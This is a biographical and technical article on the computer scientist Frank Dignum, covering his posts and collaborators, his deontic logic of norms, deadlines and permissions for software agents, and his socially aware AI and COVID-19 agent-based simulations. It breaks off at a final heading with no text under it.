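# Frank Dignum: from deontic logic in the Netherlands to socially aware AI at Umeå

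## What posts has Frank Dignum held, and with whom has he worked?

Frank Dignum (born in Amsterdam in 1961) is a Dutch computer scientist and professor of socially aware AI at Umeå University in northern Sweden. He has spent most of his career studying how software can take account of obligations, values and social habits. Much of that work concerns agents, which are programs that pursue goals and decide for themselves what to do next. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in one environment and must deal with each other. A norm is a rule about what one ought to do, may do or may not do. An agent can break a norm, but not a limit that a programmer has built into its code. In the 1990s Dignum used deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, to write norms down exactly. Later he turned increasingly to agent-based social simulation, which means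 building a computer model of a society in which each simulated person makes decisions and the overall pattern results from those decisions.

### From Amsterdam to Utrecht

Dignum took his doctorate in 1989 at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, under Reinder van de Riet. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Frank P. M. Dignum* lists his thesis as *A Language for Modelling Knowledge Bases, Based on Linguistics, Founded in Logic*. A knowledge base is a store of facts and rules from which a program can draw conclusions. His work on norms and obligation came later.

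Straight after his doctorate, Dignum went to Swaziland (now Eswatini), where he set up the computer science department at the national university in 1990 and 1991. His biography in *Social Simulation for a Crisis* (2021), a book he edited on the COVID-19 pandemic, lists him as assistant professor and chair of the department. In 1992 he moved to Lisbon and taught for a year at the Instituto Superior Técnico, the city's technical university.

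He returned to the Netherlands in 1993 as an assistant professor at Eindhoven University of Technology. Short biographies of him often omit this post and go directly from Lisbon to Utrecht. Around March 2019, he told Umeå University that he had spent almost eight years in Eindhoven. This was his longest stay anywhere before Utrecht, and he published his first work on norms during it.

Utrecht University appointed him in 2000. Its staff entry, *Dr. F.P.M. (Frank) Dignum*, gives his rank as "universitair hoofddocent", the Dutch grade below full professor, usually translated as associate professor. Umeå University's *Real AI is Social AI* (2020), a profile that followed his installation in Sweden, calls him a "professor in the Netherlands". Utrecht is the better source because it employed him, and the other biographies that give a rank agree with it. The Umeå profile probably uses "professor"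 loosely, as English speakers often do for any professorial rank.

From September 2013 to the end of January 2014 he was a fellow at NIAS, the Dutch institute for advanced study, which gives researchers time away from their usual duties. He used it to ask which social concepts a simulation needs to produce realistic patterns of group behaviour. As he described the trade-off, a theory that captures much of social life may need too much computation to run, so no simulation can test it, while one that runs easily may leave out so much that its results teach nothing about real people. His test case was the glass ceiling, the unofficial barrier that keeps women out of senior posts. The project marks a change of emphasis in his career, from agents as software towards agents as representations of people.

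Dignum took up two foreign appointments in the same decade, as an honorary principal research fellow at the University of Melbourne in 2013 and as a visiting full professor at the Technical University of Prague in 2017. His current biography at Umeå still lists the Melbourne post. The Prague post appears in neither that biography nor the 2021 book, so it may have lapsed soon after he moved to Sweden.

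### The Wallenberg chair and TAIGA

Dignum started at Umeå in February 2019. The university installed him as professor of artificial intelligence at its annual ceremony on 19 October, and he gave a public lecture that morning on developing socially acceptable AI technology. It was his first full professorship, apart from the visiting one in Prague. He kept a part-time associate professorship at Utrecht University in the Netherlands, which was still adding papers to his record in March 2026.

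The post is a Wallenberg chair, a professorship within the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP), a large Swedish research programme. The funding comes from the private Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation. According to Umeå University, the foundation had already put three billion Swedish kronor into basic research under WASP when two related Wallenberg foundations launched a sister programme, hosted by Umeå, on the social and ethical side of AI.

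In August 2020, Dignum told WASP's news service that social context shapes most human behaviour, that AI research had neglected it, and that the chair let him concentrate on it and "have greater impact than before". He also hoped to bring together people who seldom share a project, such as specialists in machine learning and researchers who study other kinds of learning and reasoning, in areas where ordinary grants are scarce. The pandemic had already postponed the first meeting of the Wallenberg chairs. WASP was funding him, so he could be expected to speak warmly of the chair, but the reason he gave fits his years of work at Utrecht.

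At Umeå he leads a research group on socially aware AI, his term for AI that uses the social context from the start when deciding what to do. The group builds computational models of norms, values, practices and conventions. His Umeå University staff page, *Frank Dignum*, lists two uses for these models: simulations of how a society will react to a new policy or a natural disaster, and chatbots that medical students can use to practise talking to patients.

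His main administrative job is running TAIGA, the university's Centre for Transdisciplinary AI. The university board adopted a strategy for AI research across all faculties in the autumn of 2021, and the centre opened a year later, on 26–28 October 2022, with Dignum already in charge. In the university's announcement of the event, *AI for the Good of All?*, Victoria Skeidsvoll listed Milind Tambe of Harvard and Ana Paiva of Lisbon among the main speakers. Both come from multi-agent research, as Dignum does. Representatives of H&M, IKEA and the mining company Boliden also attended, and the programme covered subjects from health care to art.

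TAIGA offers meeting places, seminars and support to researchers in the university's existing departments. It organises these around eight focus areas, each with its own coordinators. One is social AI, the area nearest to Dignum's research, and others cover medicine, management, art, education, and the legal and ethical side of AI. In a talk announced as the University of Bergen's *TAIGA* seminar, he argued for this breadth, saying that problems such as climate change, pandemics and migration have too many sides for any one discipline and that current machine learning does not suit them.

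His time as director of the centre was interrupted. Umeå University's *AI and Wicked Problems*, a news release from November 2024, names the law professor Markus Naarttijärvi as interim director. Dignum was back by November 2025, when the programme for the university's *TAIGA Days* listed him as director and Eva Mårell-Olsson, who studies technology in education, as co-director. The university still listed him as director in November 2026.

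At the 2025 meeting, the organisers also replaced the usual survey of the year's developments with half a day on each of four themes: AI in the Arctic, AI and power, AI for the region, and AI education. The Arctic theme includes language technology for minority languages and health care for remote settlements, which a university this far north is well placed to work on. Umeå University's *TAIGA* reported on 2 December 2026 that the centre's joint application with the AI Policy Lab, another group at the university, had won funding in a round on accountable AI that accepted 10 of 161 proposals.

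### Collaborators and students

Dignum has done nearly all his work with others, and his co-authors changed as his subject did. In the 1990s they were logicians and specialists in information systems. With John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa he wrote a long chapter, published in 1998, on how deontic logic can help to state exactly what an information system must do. In 2002 he, Virginia Dignum, Meyer and Hans Weigand, who is from the same circle, proposed a model for designing a group of agents as an organisation, fixing the overall structure before the details of any single agent.

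Of these early partners, Meyer, a colleague at Utrecht, worked with Dignum the longest. The two wrote with Mehdi Dastani in 2003 about autonomy and how agents deliberate, and with Huib Aldewereld in 2007 about turning norms into protocols, the step-by-step rules agents follow when they interact. They were still publishing together in 2015, on a formal model of opportunism.

Virginia Dignum, who is now also a professor of AI at Umeå, has been his most consistent co-author. She completed her doctorate under him at Utrecht in 2004. That year, they and Javier Vázquez-Salceda presented *A Model of Almost Everything*, an account of norms and structure in agent organisations. The two Dignums published a logic of agent organisations in 2012. By 2015 they were writing about social practices, the shared, habitual ways of doing things by which people know what to expect of each other. They published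 together again in 2026.

Dignum was working with Liz Sonenberg of the University of Melbourne before his Melbourne fellowship. In 2000 she co-wrote a paper with him on making BDI agents, which reason from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, more socially sophisticated. In 2016 they worked on how planning software can help to form teams. The same year, with Wally Smith, they published a logical analysis of conjuring tricks in a psychology journal. The subject is related to their work on agents, since a trick depends on what the audience believes and takes for granted. More recently, Dignum wrote papers with Michael Winikoff of Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, in 2022 and 2026.

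Since 2022 Dignum has worked with the logician Rineke Verbrugge, Pınar Yolum and Emre Erdogan on computational theory of mind. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants, and the group studies how a program could use a model of a person's beliefs and wants when working with them. One of their papers, from 2025, applies the idea to conflicts over privacy. In a separate group, Dignum works with Wishnu Prasetya, Dastani and Rui Prada on agents that test computer games by playing them. This work, published from 2020 to 2026, is the closest of his recent research to ordinary software engineering.

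Loïs Vanhée and Harko Verhagen have worked with Dignum on simulation. Vanhée finished his doctorate under Dignum at Utrecht in 2015, and Verhagen is a professor at Stockholm University. Both were among the fourteen people who wrote the introduction to *Social Simulation for a Crisis*, the team's account of its pandemic model, ASSOCC. Both have continued to publish with him, often with Maarten Jensen, another member of that team.

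The Mathematics Genealogy Project credits Dignum with 15 doctoral students between 1996 and 2023, and with 30 academic descendants, counting their own students. The earliest is Lambèr Royakkers, who graduated at Tilburg while Dignum worked in Eindhoven. Davide Grossi and Aldewereld both graduated at Utrecht in 2007 and made careers in the field. That year, Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum published a logical analysis of who is responsible for what in an organisation. Grossi has since supervised doctoral students of his own, and he and Dignum signed a 2020 research agenda for hybrid intelligence, systems in which people and AI complement each other. Aldewereld moved to Delft. In 2017 he and Dignum were both on the steering committee of COIN, a workshop series on norms and organisations in agent systems, according to COIN's *Committees* page.

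### Conferences, projects and honours

Dignum brought AAMAS, the main conference on agents, to Utrecht in July 2005. The conference began in 2002 as a merger of three older meetings. Its *Call for Participation* lists him as local organisation chair, responsible for the practical side, for an event with 29 workshops and 13 tutorials. AAMAS counted 777 attendees from 44 countries. Dignum was also the first-named editor of the proceedings.

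IFAAMAS, the foundation behind the conference, has 27 directors who serve six-year terms. Its board page lists Dignum with his Utrecht affiliation but without dates, so the exact years of his term are uncertain. In his biography of March 2019, he wrote that he "has been" on the board, which suggests that his term was over by then.

He also helped to organise ECAI, the European conference on artificial intelligence. When it met in The Hague in 2016, he was one of seven editors of its proceedings, which covered all of AI and not only agents.

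He has been involved for longer with PAAMS, a conference series on practical applications of agents. He co-edited a volume for it in 2010 and its proceedings in 2022 and 2023, and was on its advisory board for 2026. Around 2010 he was also active in a workshop series on agents for games and simulations, which held its second meeting in Toronto in May 2010. He edited a book in that field with Jeffrey Bradshaw, Barry Silverman and Willem van Doesburg. Games let agent researchers test characters that had to behave believably towards a human player, and his later training chatbots have to do much the same.

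Two projects with European Union funding, MEMO and ALIVE, had him as technical coordinator. Both had ended by 2019.

His chief honour is the fellowship he received in 2014 from the European association for AI, then called ECCAI and renamed EurAI two years later. ECCAI's nomination rules for that year capped fellows at 3 per cent of the membership of its national societies. Ann Nowé, who chaired the Benelux society for AI, announced the award to its members. She praised the range of his work, from formal methods to the cognitive and social side of agents, and put the number of his co-authors at about 200. In March 2019 he reported an h-index of 54, meaning that 54 of his publications had at least 54 citations each. The Bergen seminar notice lists 22 books and more than 300 papers. Many of the books are proceedings that he edited with others.

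One journal that Dignum started seems to have failed. In the 2019 biography he wrote that he had "just started" an *International Journal on Socio-Cognitive Systems*, and in February 2020 Umeå introduced him as editor in chief of a journal with a slightly different name. Submissions were already open, and INESC-ID, the Lisbon research institute where Prada works, promised an official launch early in 2020 and an opening editorial "very soon" in a notice titled *Socio-Cognitive Systems Journal*. There is no record that an issue appeared, and Dignum's current biography at Umeå omits the journal.

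There is also no record that he held office in the European Social Simulation Association (ESSA). ESSA's *Election of the Management Committee 2018-2020* (2018) does not list him as a candidate, and he is not on the 2026 committee, which is led by Verhagen. He has had papers in the proceedings of the Social Simulation Conference, the field's European meeting, for every year from 2021 to 2025.

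## How did his logic of obligation become a theory of software agents with norms?

Dignum came to norms through databases. A database designer specifies constraints, for instance that nobody's recorded age may go down, and the software rejects any entry that breaks one. This works for constraints that always hold in reality, but people can break rules. A library wants its books back within three weeks, but if its software rejected any entry that broke this rule, it could not record that a book is late. In their long 1998 chapter, *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum call such rules soft constraints. The system has to record the violation, label it as one and determine the consequence, which in their library example is a two-dollar fine.

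### Defining obligation by violation

Deontic logic was the obvious tool because it separates what ought to be from what is. In the standard version, which goes back to a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, something ought to be the case if it holds in every ideal alternative to the present world. This definition works poorly for specifying what should happen once a book is overdue, because no books are overdue in the ideal worlds.

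Meyer had found a different starting point in 1988. The logician Alan Ross Anderson had proposed in the 1950s that an obligation is simply a link between failure and a bad state of affairs, which he wrote as V. Anderson's version had too many unwanted consequences, as Meyer recalls in *Deontic Dynamic Logic* (2019), and it left unclear whether obligations concern states or actions. Meyer tied them to actions. He used dynamic logic, which computer scientists had developed for reasoning about what programs do. Its basic formula, [a]X, means that X is true in every state to which action a can lead. The deontic concepts then become definitions:

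- F(a) = [a]V: an action is forbidden if doing it always leads to a violation state.
- O(a) = [not-a]V: an action is obligatory if not doing it always leads to a violation state.
- P(a) = not F(a): an action is permitted if it is not forbidden, so at least one way of doing it avoids a violation.

If a buyer must pay after delivery, the contract clause is [deliver]O(pay). Replacing O(pay) by its definition gives [deliver][not-pay]V, so a delivery followed by anything other than payment ends in a violation. Before delivery, the clause requires nothing of the buyer. If the designer labels this violation V-pay, a second rule, V-pay → O(pay-surcharge), can require the buyer to pay a surcharge, so the system has instructions for what follows a failure to pay.

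Defining what it means not to do an action turned out to be the hard part. Meyer treats each step as a set of actions performed at the same time, so not paying is any step that does not include paying. Failing to "deliver, then pay" means either not delivering, or delivering and then not paying. A contract needs that distinction because a different party is at fault in each case. But this treatment of negation made the logic so intricate that later work, including Dignum's on permission, often kept to simple actions. Cruder simplifications are risky. Meyer cites a 2008 analysis by Albert Anglberger, who left out some of the refinements, added a counterpart of an axiom from the standard logic, and could then derive that no possible action is forbidden.

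The definitions also depended only on the state after an action, so if a buyer in default made coffee and was still in default afterwards, making coffee counted as forbidden. In 1994, Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa solved this by comparing the states before and after the action. An action that creates a violation is a deterioration, one that removes a violation is an improvement, and one that does neither is indifferent. Ron van der Meyden pointed out that killing the president and then doing something harmless could count as permitted if the final state was good. He fixed this by judging every transition in the sequence.

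### The paradoxes

Philosophers had been collecting objections to deontic logic for decades. One was that, in the standard system, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. Meyer and colleagues thought most such results were harmless for engineers. If "ought" means "ideally", the letter is posted in every ideal world, so "posted or burnt" is true there too, and this won't mislead anyone writing a specification. They wrote that computer scientists would use deontic logic as they needed it, "not being bothered by old and profound questions".

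They made an exception for duties that arise when somebody has already broken another duty. Suppose a system should have no errors, should give a warning if there is an error, and should give no warning if there is none. Suppose also that there is an error. An engineer would accept these requirements together, but a natural translation into the standard logic produces a contradiction. The first and third requirements imply that there should be no warning, while the second requirement and the actual error imply that there should be one.

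For duties about states, the three authors indexed each obligation to a frame of reference, so that what is ideal and what is second best no longer conflict. For duties about actions, dynamic logic already orders them in time. If a seller must deliver, must send an invoice after delivering and must not send one otherwise, then a seller who fails to deliver has violated a duty and is also forbidden to send the invoice, and the two do not contradict each other. The authors admit that dynamic logic can describe what would follow if somebody did something, but cannot state that anybody actually did it.

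### What a permission covers

The engineer's reply is less convincing for permissions, because people act on them. A host who says "you may have tea or coffee" is offering a choice, but under Meyer's definition the sentence is true even if tea is allowed and coffee forbidden, since one acceptable way of having "tea or coffee" is enough. Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa (1994) give a more drastic example in *Contextual Permission*: permission to talk to the president implies permission to talk to the president or shoot him.

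They noticed that the problem can occur without the word "or". For example, permission to fire a gun while aiming in the air implies permission to fire a gun. Changing only the meaning of "or" would not fix this, so they redefined permission. In their strong sense, P(a) means that no way of doing a leads to a violation, so "tea or coffee" is permitted only if both are.

The new definition has the opposite fault, because permission to fire a gun now covers firing it while aiming at the president. In ordinary speech, a ban on opening the window applies whatever else one does at the same time, but permission to open it does not extend to turning on the heater as well. Dignum and his coauthors therefore added an operator, *only*, for performing an action and nothing else. This was too narrow, since somebody who may open the window may presumably also watch television. In the final version, each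 action has a context, a list of other things that may accompany it. A context is safe if nothing on the list changes the relevant effects of the action. A safe context for firing a gun can include chewing gum but not aiming at the president.

One action can be safe to add to another without the reverse being true. If opening the window is permitted only while closing the door, then opening the window is safe to add to closing the door, but closing the door changes whether opening the window is permitted. Permission and prohibition are also no longer exact opposites, and many actions are neither permitted nor prohibited. The paper presents this as an advantage, with some reason, since few rule books mention everything.

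In 1996 they published a full version, *Free choice and contextually permitted actions*, which covers both weak and strong permission. The solution blocks the bad inferences, but someone must still list the harmless accompaniments. They concede that finding the largest safe context is not simple, but suggest using default contexts and point out that in practice one usually needs to check only a particular event. This is manageable for a library system with a few dozen actions, but much harder for a program that may meet situations its designer never considered.

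### Why duties need deadlines

A buyer obliged to pay "at some time" can never be shown to have broken the obligation, because they may still pay later. Meyer's O(pay) is too strict, because it requires payment in the very next step. Commercial duties lie between these extremes and need deadlines. Deadlines also brought Dignum's logic closer to agents. Dignum and Kuiper (1997), in *Combining dynamic deontic logic and temporal logic for the specification of deadlines*, describe an agent that constantly monitors its agenda to decide what to do next. Formally, the agenda is a set of obligations with times attached.

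In 2004, Dignum, Broersen and colleagues gave a fuller treatment in *Meeting the Deadline*, using CTL, a temporal logic in which the present branches into many possible futures. A deadline is any condition that becomes true at some point, such as the end of the month. They write O_a(p ≤ d) for the obligation of agent a to bring about p before d. Under their first, simple definition, in every possible future, if d arrives and the agent has not brought about p, the agent is in violation at that moment.

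Oddly, this definition obliges an agent to pay if it is going to pay in every possible future anyway. No future then contains a missed deadline, so the condition holds trivially. Dignum and his co-authors traced the fault to a missing causal link: their first definition made failure sufficient for a violation, but not necessary. The second definition requires the deadline to arrive and allows no violation before it. If the agent acts in time, there is no violation afterwards either. If it does not, the violation lasts from the deadline onwards. This does not fully solve the problem, because an agent that acts in time in every possible future, and never commits any violation, still satisfies the definition if the deadline arrives.

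Other details depend on the contract. A duty to submit a conference paper lapses at the deadline, because a late paper is useless. A duty to pay a traffic fine persists after the deadline, and mortgage payments recur. The authors also make duties personal, so the agent must see to the result itself. If someone promises to write an introduction and a co-author gets tired of waiting and writes it, the person who promised has not met the obligation.

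They also found that a single violation mark per agent is not enough. Under the second definition, a tenant who paid January's rent on time could never be in violation over February's. Giving each obligation its own identifier solves that, but then a duty to pay a conference fee and a later ban on paying conference fees no longer conflict in the logic, because they refer to different violations. They did not fully resolve this problem.

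This logic is complex for an obligation as simple as "pay by Friday", and one can fairly object that reasoning with it takes too much computation. Doing some of the reasoning before the agent runs partly answers this objection. Apart from the idea of an agent seeing to something, the definitions reduce to ordinary CTL, for which engineers already had automatic checking tools. A designer can also state a deadline separately from the plan for meeting it, and check a contract before any agent has worked out what to do.

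### Agents that know the rules

In the library example, a person breaks the rule and the software keeps the record. Dignum next put the rule inside the program whose behaviour it governs. His *Autonomous agents with norms* (1999) separates norms into three levels. Conventions hold generally in the agent's environment, contracts bind the particular agents that make them, and private norms belong to the individual agent. A buying agent might work under a general convention that buyers pay for what they receive, a contract to pay one supplier within 30 days, and its own rule never to spend its last reserves. Some norms arise through speech acts, which are utterances that perform an action, as when an agent's promise to pay creates an obligation to do so.

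Dignum fitted these norms into the standard BDI design, in which beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are states it would like to reach, and intentions are goals it has committed to. Such an agent repeatedly takes in new information, updates its beliefs, lists possible goals, commits to some of them, and carries out the next step of a plan.

Norms can enter this loop at more than one point. When the goods arrive, the contract adds "pay the supplier" to the list of possible goals, even though the agent's own desires would not have put it there. When the agent chooses a plan, the norm counts against any that spends the money elsewhere. In 2000 Dignum, Liz Sonenberg and others proposed a modified loop along these lines. They also answered the complaint that norms slow an agent down, arguing that an agent that normally follows a norm does not have to work out every case from scratch.

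*Deliberative Normative Agents* (Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues, 2000) sets out principles and an architecture for agents that represent norms explicitly, can tell each other about them, and can decide whether to adopt them. A norm affects how an agent generates and selects both goals and plans, but the agent can still decide to violate it. If paying on time would mean defaulting on a larger debt, the buying agent can pay late, knowing that this is a violation and what the consequences will be.

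A programmer can prevent an agent from breaking a rule by removing the forbidden option. This requires no monitoring or fines, and it guarantees compliance, which an agent that deliberates cannot do. Designers of electronic institutions, online environments in which agents trade or negotiate under fixed rules, often did this by having internal programs filter everything that outside agents tried to do.

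Castelfranchi and colleagues answered that breaking a norm intelligently can be useful, because no rule-maker foresees every case. Another reason to allow violations is that the library system does not control the borrower, just as the operator of an open marketplace does not control agents that other people have built. Two norms may also conflict, so that the agent must break one of them. These are good reasons to leave many norms breakable, but a hard limit is still the better design where a rule is precise, the system controls the action and no exception is worth having.

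### Organisations, and rules that software can check

Once agents can disobey, somebody has to look after the system as a whole. In *Organizing Multiagent Systems*, Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Dignum (2005) argued that no existing design method for complex domains covered the perspectives of both the individual agent and the organisation. Their framework was OMNI (Organizational Model for Normative Institutions). *A Model of Almost Everything* describes its aim as balancing the organisation's requirements with its members' autonomy. The designer therefore states the system's goals without reference to the particular agents that will populate it.

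The framework relies mainly on roles. Each role, such as buyer or auctioneer, comes with objectives and norms that any agent taking the role adopts, whoever built it. The framework divides interactions into scenes, like those of a play. The script for a scene sets landmarks, which are states the participants should reach, such as "price agreed" and "goods delivered". It can let the agents choose how to get from one landmark to the next. The framework is meant to cover both closed systems with fixed participants and open ones that outside agents can join.

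Organisations seldom write their rules in terms that software can check. "It is forbidden to discriminate on the basis of age" is easy to write in deontic logic as F(discriminate(x, y, age)), but no agent is likely to have an action called "discriminate" for a monitor to detect. In *OMNI Introducing Social Structure, Norms and Ontologies into Agent Organizations*, Virginia Dignum, Vázquez-Salceda and Frank Dignum (2005) translate such rules into software through three levels. The abstract level contains the organisation's statutes and values. At the concrete level, the designer refines these into norms, roles, landmarks and more exact concepts, which are turned into a working system at the implementation level.

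For a recruitment agency, the abstract ban on age discrimination might become the concrete norm that whoever draws up the shortlist may not use a candidate's date of birth. At the implementation level, a monitor could record a violation whenever the shortlisting agent requests that field. The link between the levels is a decision that, in this agency, looking up the date of birth counts as discriminating by age.

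That decision is also the method's weakest point. An agent that never looks at the date of birth can still infer a candidate's age from the year of graduation, and it will then pass the check while breaking the rule the check was meant to enforce. Dividing the work into levels does not prevent this, but it lets people trace each check back to the value behind it, so somebody who finds the loophole can see which step of the translation to change.

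By 2006 this kind of work had a name, normative multi-agent systems. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (2006), Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen suggested that norms might be essential for artificial agents that work with people, because norms are a key part of human social intelligence. But people also rely on habits and conventions that nobody has laid down as rules. In *Social rules for agent systems* (2020), Mellema, Jensen and Dignum observed that most papers on agents still dealt with norms, conventions or social practices one at a time, and that it was unclear whether a norm grows out of a practice or a convention.

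## What does he mean by socially aware AI, and how did it fare in the pandemic?

Dignum argues that an AI system working among people should look for solutions they find socially acceptable, which are not always the optimal ones. In its 2020 profile, Umeå University illustrated this with a care robot that has to give a patient a pill while visitors are in the room. The robot can insist on the pill at once or wait until the visitors have gone. If the timing is not critical, waiting is probably better, because a patient embarrassed in front of friends may refuse the next pill too. The university also gave the example of a negotiation program, which could force the best possible deal on the other side or concede something so that they will want to deal again.

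In principle, a designer could make waiting the optimal solution by adding a penalty for embarrassment, but the designer would have to think of every such penalty beforehand and put a number on it. Dignum would rather have the robot recognise what kind of situation it is in and work out from that what people expect. This is also why he thinks a social layer added afterwards is not enough. A blinking eye on a screen, the profile's example of a superficial addition, may make the robot look friendlier, but it does not change the robot's decision to interrupt the visit.

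### Why norms were not enough

A norm such as "never give medicine in front of visitors" would settle whether to give the pill, but it would be wrong if the pill was urgent or the visitor was the daughter who usually helps. Somebody would first have to translate a vaguer norm, such as "be discreet", into specific rules, as with the recruitment agency's ban on age discrimination. Dignum (2022), in *Social Practices*, gives "drive carefully" as an example of a vague norm.

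He wanted something looser that would give an agent a rough idea of what to expect and leave the rest open, and he found it in the sociologists' idea of a social practice. Practices differ from conventions, such as driving on one side of the road, which people follow because they benefit from coordinating. A practice makes coordination smoother but need not be the best way to achieve it. For example, an audience sits down when it sees rows of chairs, although it could listen standing up.

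The same behaviour can be a practice, a convention and a norm. Mellema and colleagues describe how pedestrians may at first keep right out of habit, then because it prevents collisions. Eventually they may think it proper, and keep right even on an empty street at night. Unlike a law, which remains a law even if few people obey it, a practice disappears when people stop doing it.

Dignum also had a programming reason for treating context separately. Suppose an agent has two rules for getting children to school: if there was frost, start the car from an external power supply and drive; otherwise, just drive. If the power cable will not attach, the agent tries the second rule, but the car will not start. The programmer can restrict that rule to mornings without frost, but then the agent has no plan left and the children stay at home. Each further condition multiplies the number of rules. Dignum's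 remedy is to use the context first to select the relevant rules, and to keep it separate from the conditions that a particular plan needs in order to work.

### Taking the children to school

Sociologists divide a practice into materials, competences and meaning. Dignum found these notions too vague to program and rearranged them into four groups, which he illustrates with the school run:

- **Context:** the roles, the people who fill them, the objects they use and what these make possible, and the place and time. Here there are parents, children and neighbours, with cars, bikes, coats and school bags, on the route from home to school.
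- **Meaning:** the purpose, the values that the practice promotes, and what an action counts as socially. The purpose is to get the children to school on time, which counts as showing respect for the teacher.
- **Expectations:** the usual order of events, the norms, typical responses to events, and how the practice starts and ends. The children get ready, get into the car and get out at school about 20 minutes later. Everyone wears a seat belt, and the parent checks the children's.
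- **Activities:** the actions that people usually take and the skills they need. A parent must be able to drive and know where to park. Singing in the car is possible, but nobody has to.

In Dignum's example, Fred normally takes the children on his way to work, while his wife Sonja picks up a colleague and drives the other way. One morning Fred has an important presentation. The end of breakfast starts the practice, and both parents know what has to happen next. The practice requires a parent who can drive, but not Fred in particular, so Sonja can take over without changing the rest of the plan. A planner that minimised driving would still send Fred, because Sonja has to make a detour. But her detour gives Fred time and peace of mind, and it affects how the two deal with each other later.

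The formal version therefore gives activities both physical results, such as the children being at school, and social ones. It extends the dynamic logic of Dignum's early work, including its violation marks, with operators for beliefs, goals, abilities and joint actions.

The paper claims "a complete formalization" in its subtitle, but it treats every practice as given and fixed. The sociologist Elizabeth Shove, on whom Dignum relies, holds that people adapt a practice each time they perform it. He only sketches how an agent might keep up with such changes. Until that works, somebody has to write out each practice by hand, which brings back part of the burden he wanted to remove.

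### How values rank plans

A practice usually leaves an agent with more than one acceptable plan, and the agent can use values to choose between them. In 2017 Dignum, Stephen Cranefield, Michael Winikoff and Virginia Dignum applied this idea to BDI agents in *No Pizza for You*, a conference paper on value-based plan selection. The approach is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that all people have the same basic values but rank them differently.

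Driving children to school promotes self-enhancement, since a large car can show off the parents' wealth, while cycling promotes self-transcendence, which includes concern for others and for nature. Both plans get the children to school, so an agent that ranks self-transcendence higher chooses to cycle.

With a strict ranking, however, the agent would always serve its highest value and neglect the rest. The group's solution, which Kammler, Onnes and colleagues describe in *Social Simulations for Intelligently Beating COVID-19*, treats each need as a tank of water that slowly drains. The agent checks every tank's level, so even a low-priority need gets attention once its tank is nearly empty. This design became the core of Dignum's pandemic model.

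### One simulated person in the pandemic

On 16 March 2020 Dignum e-mailed doctoral students and colleagues to ask who would help him build a simulation of the COVID-19 crisis. The team called it ASSOCC, for Agent-based Social Simulation of the Coronavirus Crisis. The project had no plan, no end date and no grant of its own, although *Social Simulation for a Crisis* acknowledges partial support for its research from the Wallenberg programmes. Half the team were doctoral students. The team had no epidemiologists but consulted some.

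Standard epidemic models sort people into groups, such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and move them between groups with fixed probabilities. To represent a school closure, the modeller lowers the contact rate. But if the children go to their grandparents, or families take turns looking after them, contacts may increase. *Analysing the combined health, social and economic impacts of the coronavirus pandemic* (Dignum, Davidsson and colleagues, 2020) proposed simulating what people do and letting the contacts follow from that.

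Each simulated day has four steps, and at each step every person picks an activity. The options depend on the person's job, the time and which places are open. A shop assistant normally has to go to the shop, while someone with an office job may be able to work at home. The person then compares the options by how well they would satisfy five needs: safety, belonging, self-esteem, autonomy and survival. Kammler and colleagues sketch the choice as a formula:

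choose the activity d with the highest sum, over all needs n, of w(n) × sat(n, d)

Here w(n) is the weight of a need for this person, and sat(n, d) is how far activity d would satisfy it. Values, age and national culture all affect the weights. In an invented example with only three needs, suppose someone gives safety a weight of 0.5, belonging 0.3 and autonomy 0.2. Staying at home satisfies these needs to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, for a weighted total of 0.45. Going to the shops satisfies them to 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, for a total of 0.48, so this person goes out. A more cautious person, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, gets 0.52 for home and 0.44 for the shops, and stays in.

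Rules affect people's decisions through compliance, which is part of the need for safety. Breaking lockdown reduces compliance, but lockdown also reduces autonomy, and a person whose autonomy falls low enough may go out anyway. The need for food is fully met by two weeks' supplies at home, which only shopping can replenish, even if shopping is risky. People act on what they believe about their own health. Those who develop symptoms do so after six days on average, and until then they behave as if they were well.

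If the shopper is infected, everyone they meet at the shop runs a risk. That risk depends on how long ago the shopper caught the virus, how severe the symptoms are and what the shopper is doing. The purchase also affects the economy. Shops and workplaces pay wages, people spend them and pay tax, and the government uses the tax for subsidies, hospitals and schools.

### Schools, wages, tests and an app

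The school scenario had about 330 people and was run 40 times. Schools closed as soon as one person was infected, and one adult in each family had to work at home to look after the children. In the cases the paper compares, the number of infected people peaked at around 210 and 215 after about ten days, with 80 and 78 deaths. The paper calls the differences "not significant". *Computer model shows effect corona policies*, an article in Delft University of Technology's magazine Delta, put the peak at 215 with schools closed and 200 without the closure.

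The team traced the result to the weekends. Parents who had been at home all week felt a greater need for company and went to non-essential shops, where they met people from outside their usual circle. An advantage of simulating individuals is that results can be traced in this way. But the paper also concludes that closing schools "only increases" the spread, which is too strong a claim because it calls the differences insignificant. They show at most that closing the schools did not help in this model. The figures also could not serve as a forecast for an actual town, because 80 deaths among 330 people is nearly a quarter of the population, many times the real death rate of COVID-19.

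In a second scenario, the simulated government locked the town down after the first infection. When it gave no financial support, there were hardly any deaths, but money circulated more slowly. Non-essential shops survived only because the model let them postpone rent and loan payments. When the government paid their staff's wages, people's savings rose slightly because they had little to spend money on, but the government's reserves soon ran down.

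Kammler and colleagues simulated testing policies among 1,002 people with an Italian mix of households and averaged the results over 30 runs. They allowed 50 tests a day at the request of the Italian government, which they name as their stakeholder. The best policy gave priority to health-care and education workers, used the remaining tests on everyone else and isolated the whole household of anyone who tested positive. Testing only the elderly brought little benefit because retired people had few contacts with other age groups. Deaths stayed about the same under every policy. In its book, the team says that a regional government requested the testing study, calls the results "not very promising" and reports that the policy went no further.

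The tracing-app scenario attracted the most attention. Dignum's team ran it in April 2020, while the Dutch were debating whether such an app would work and how it would affect privacy. In *Deployment and Effects of an App for Tracking and Tracing Contacts*, Vanhée, Jensen and colleagues (2021) varied the share of people who used the app. With more users the peak was slightly lower, but total infections never fell by more than 10 per cent. The app reduced infections in most public places but increased them at home. The team's software could handle only about 2,000 people per run, the population of a village.

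### Did it predict the pandemic?

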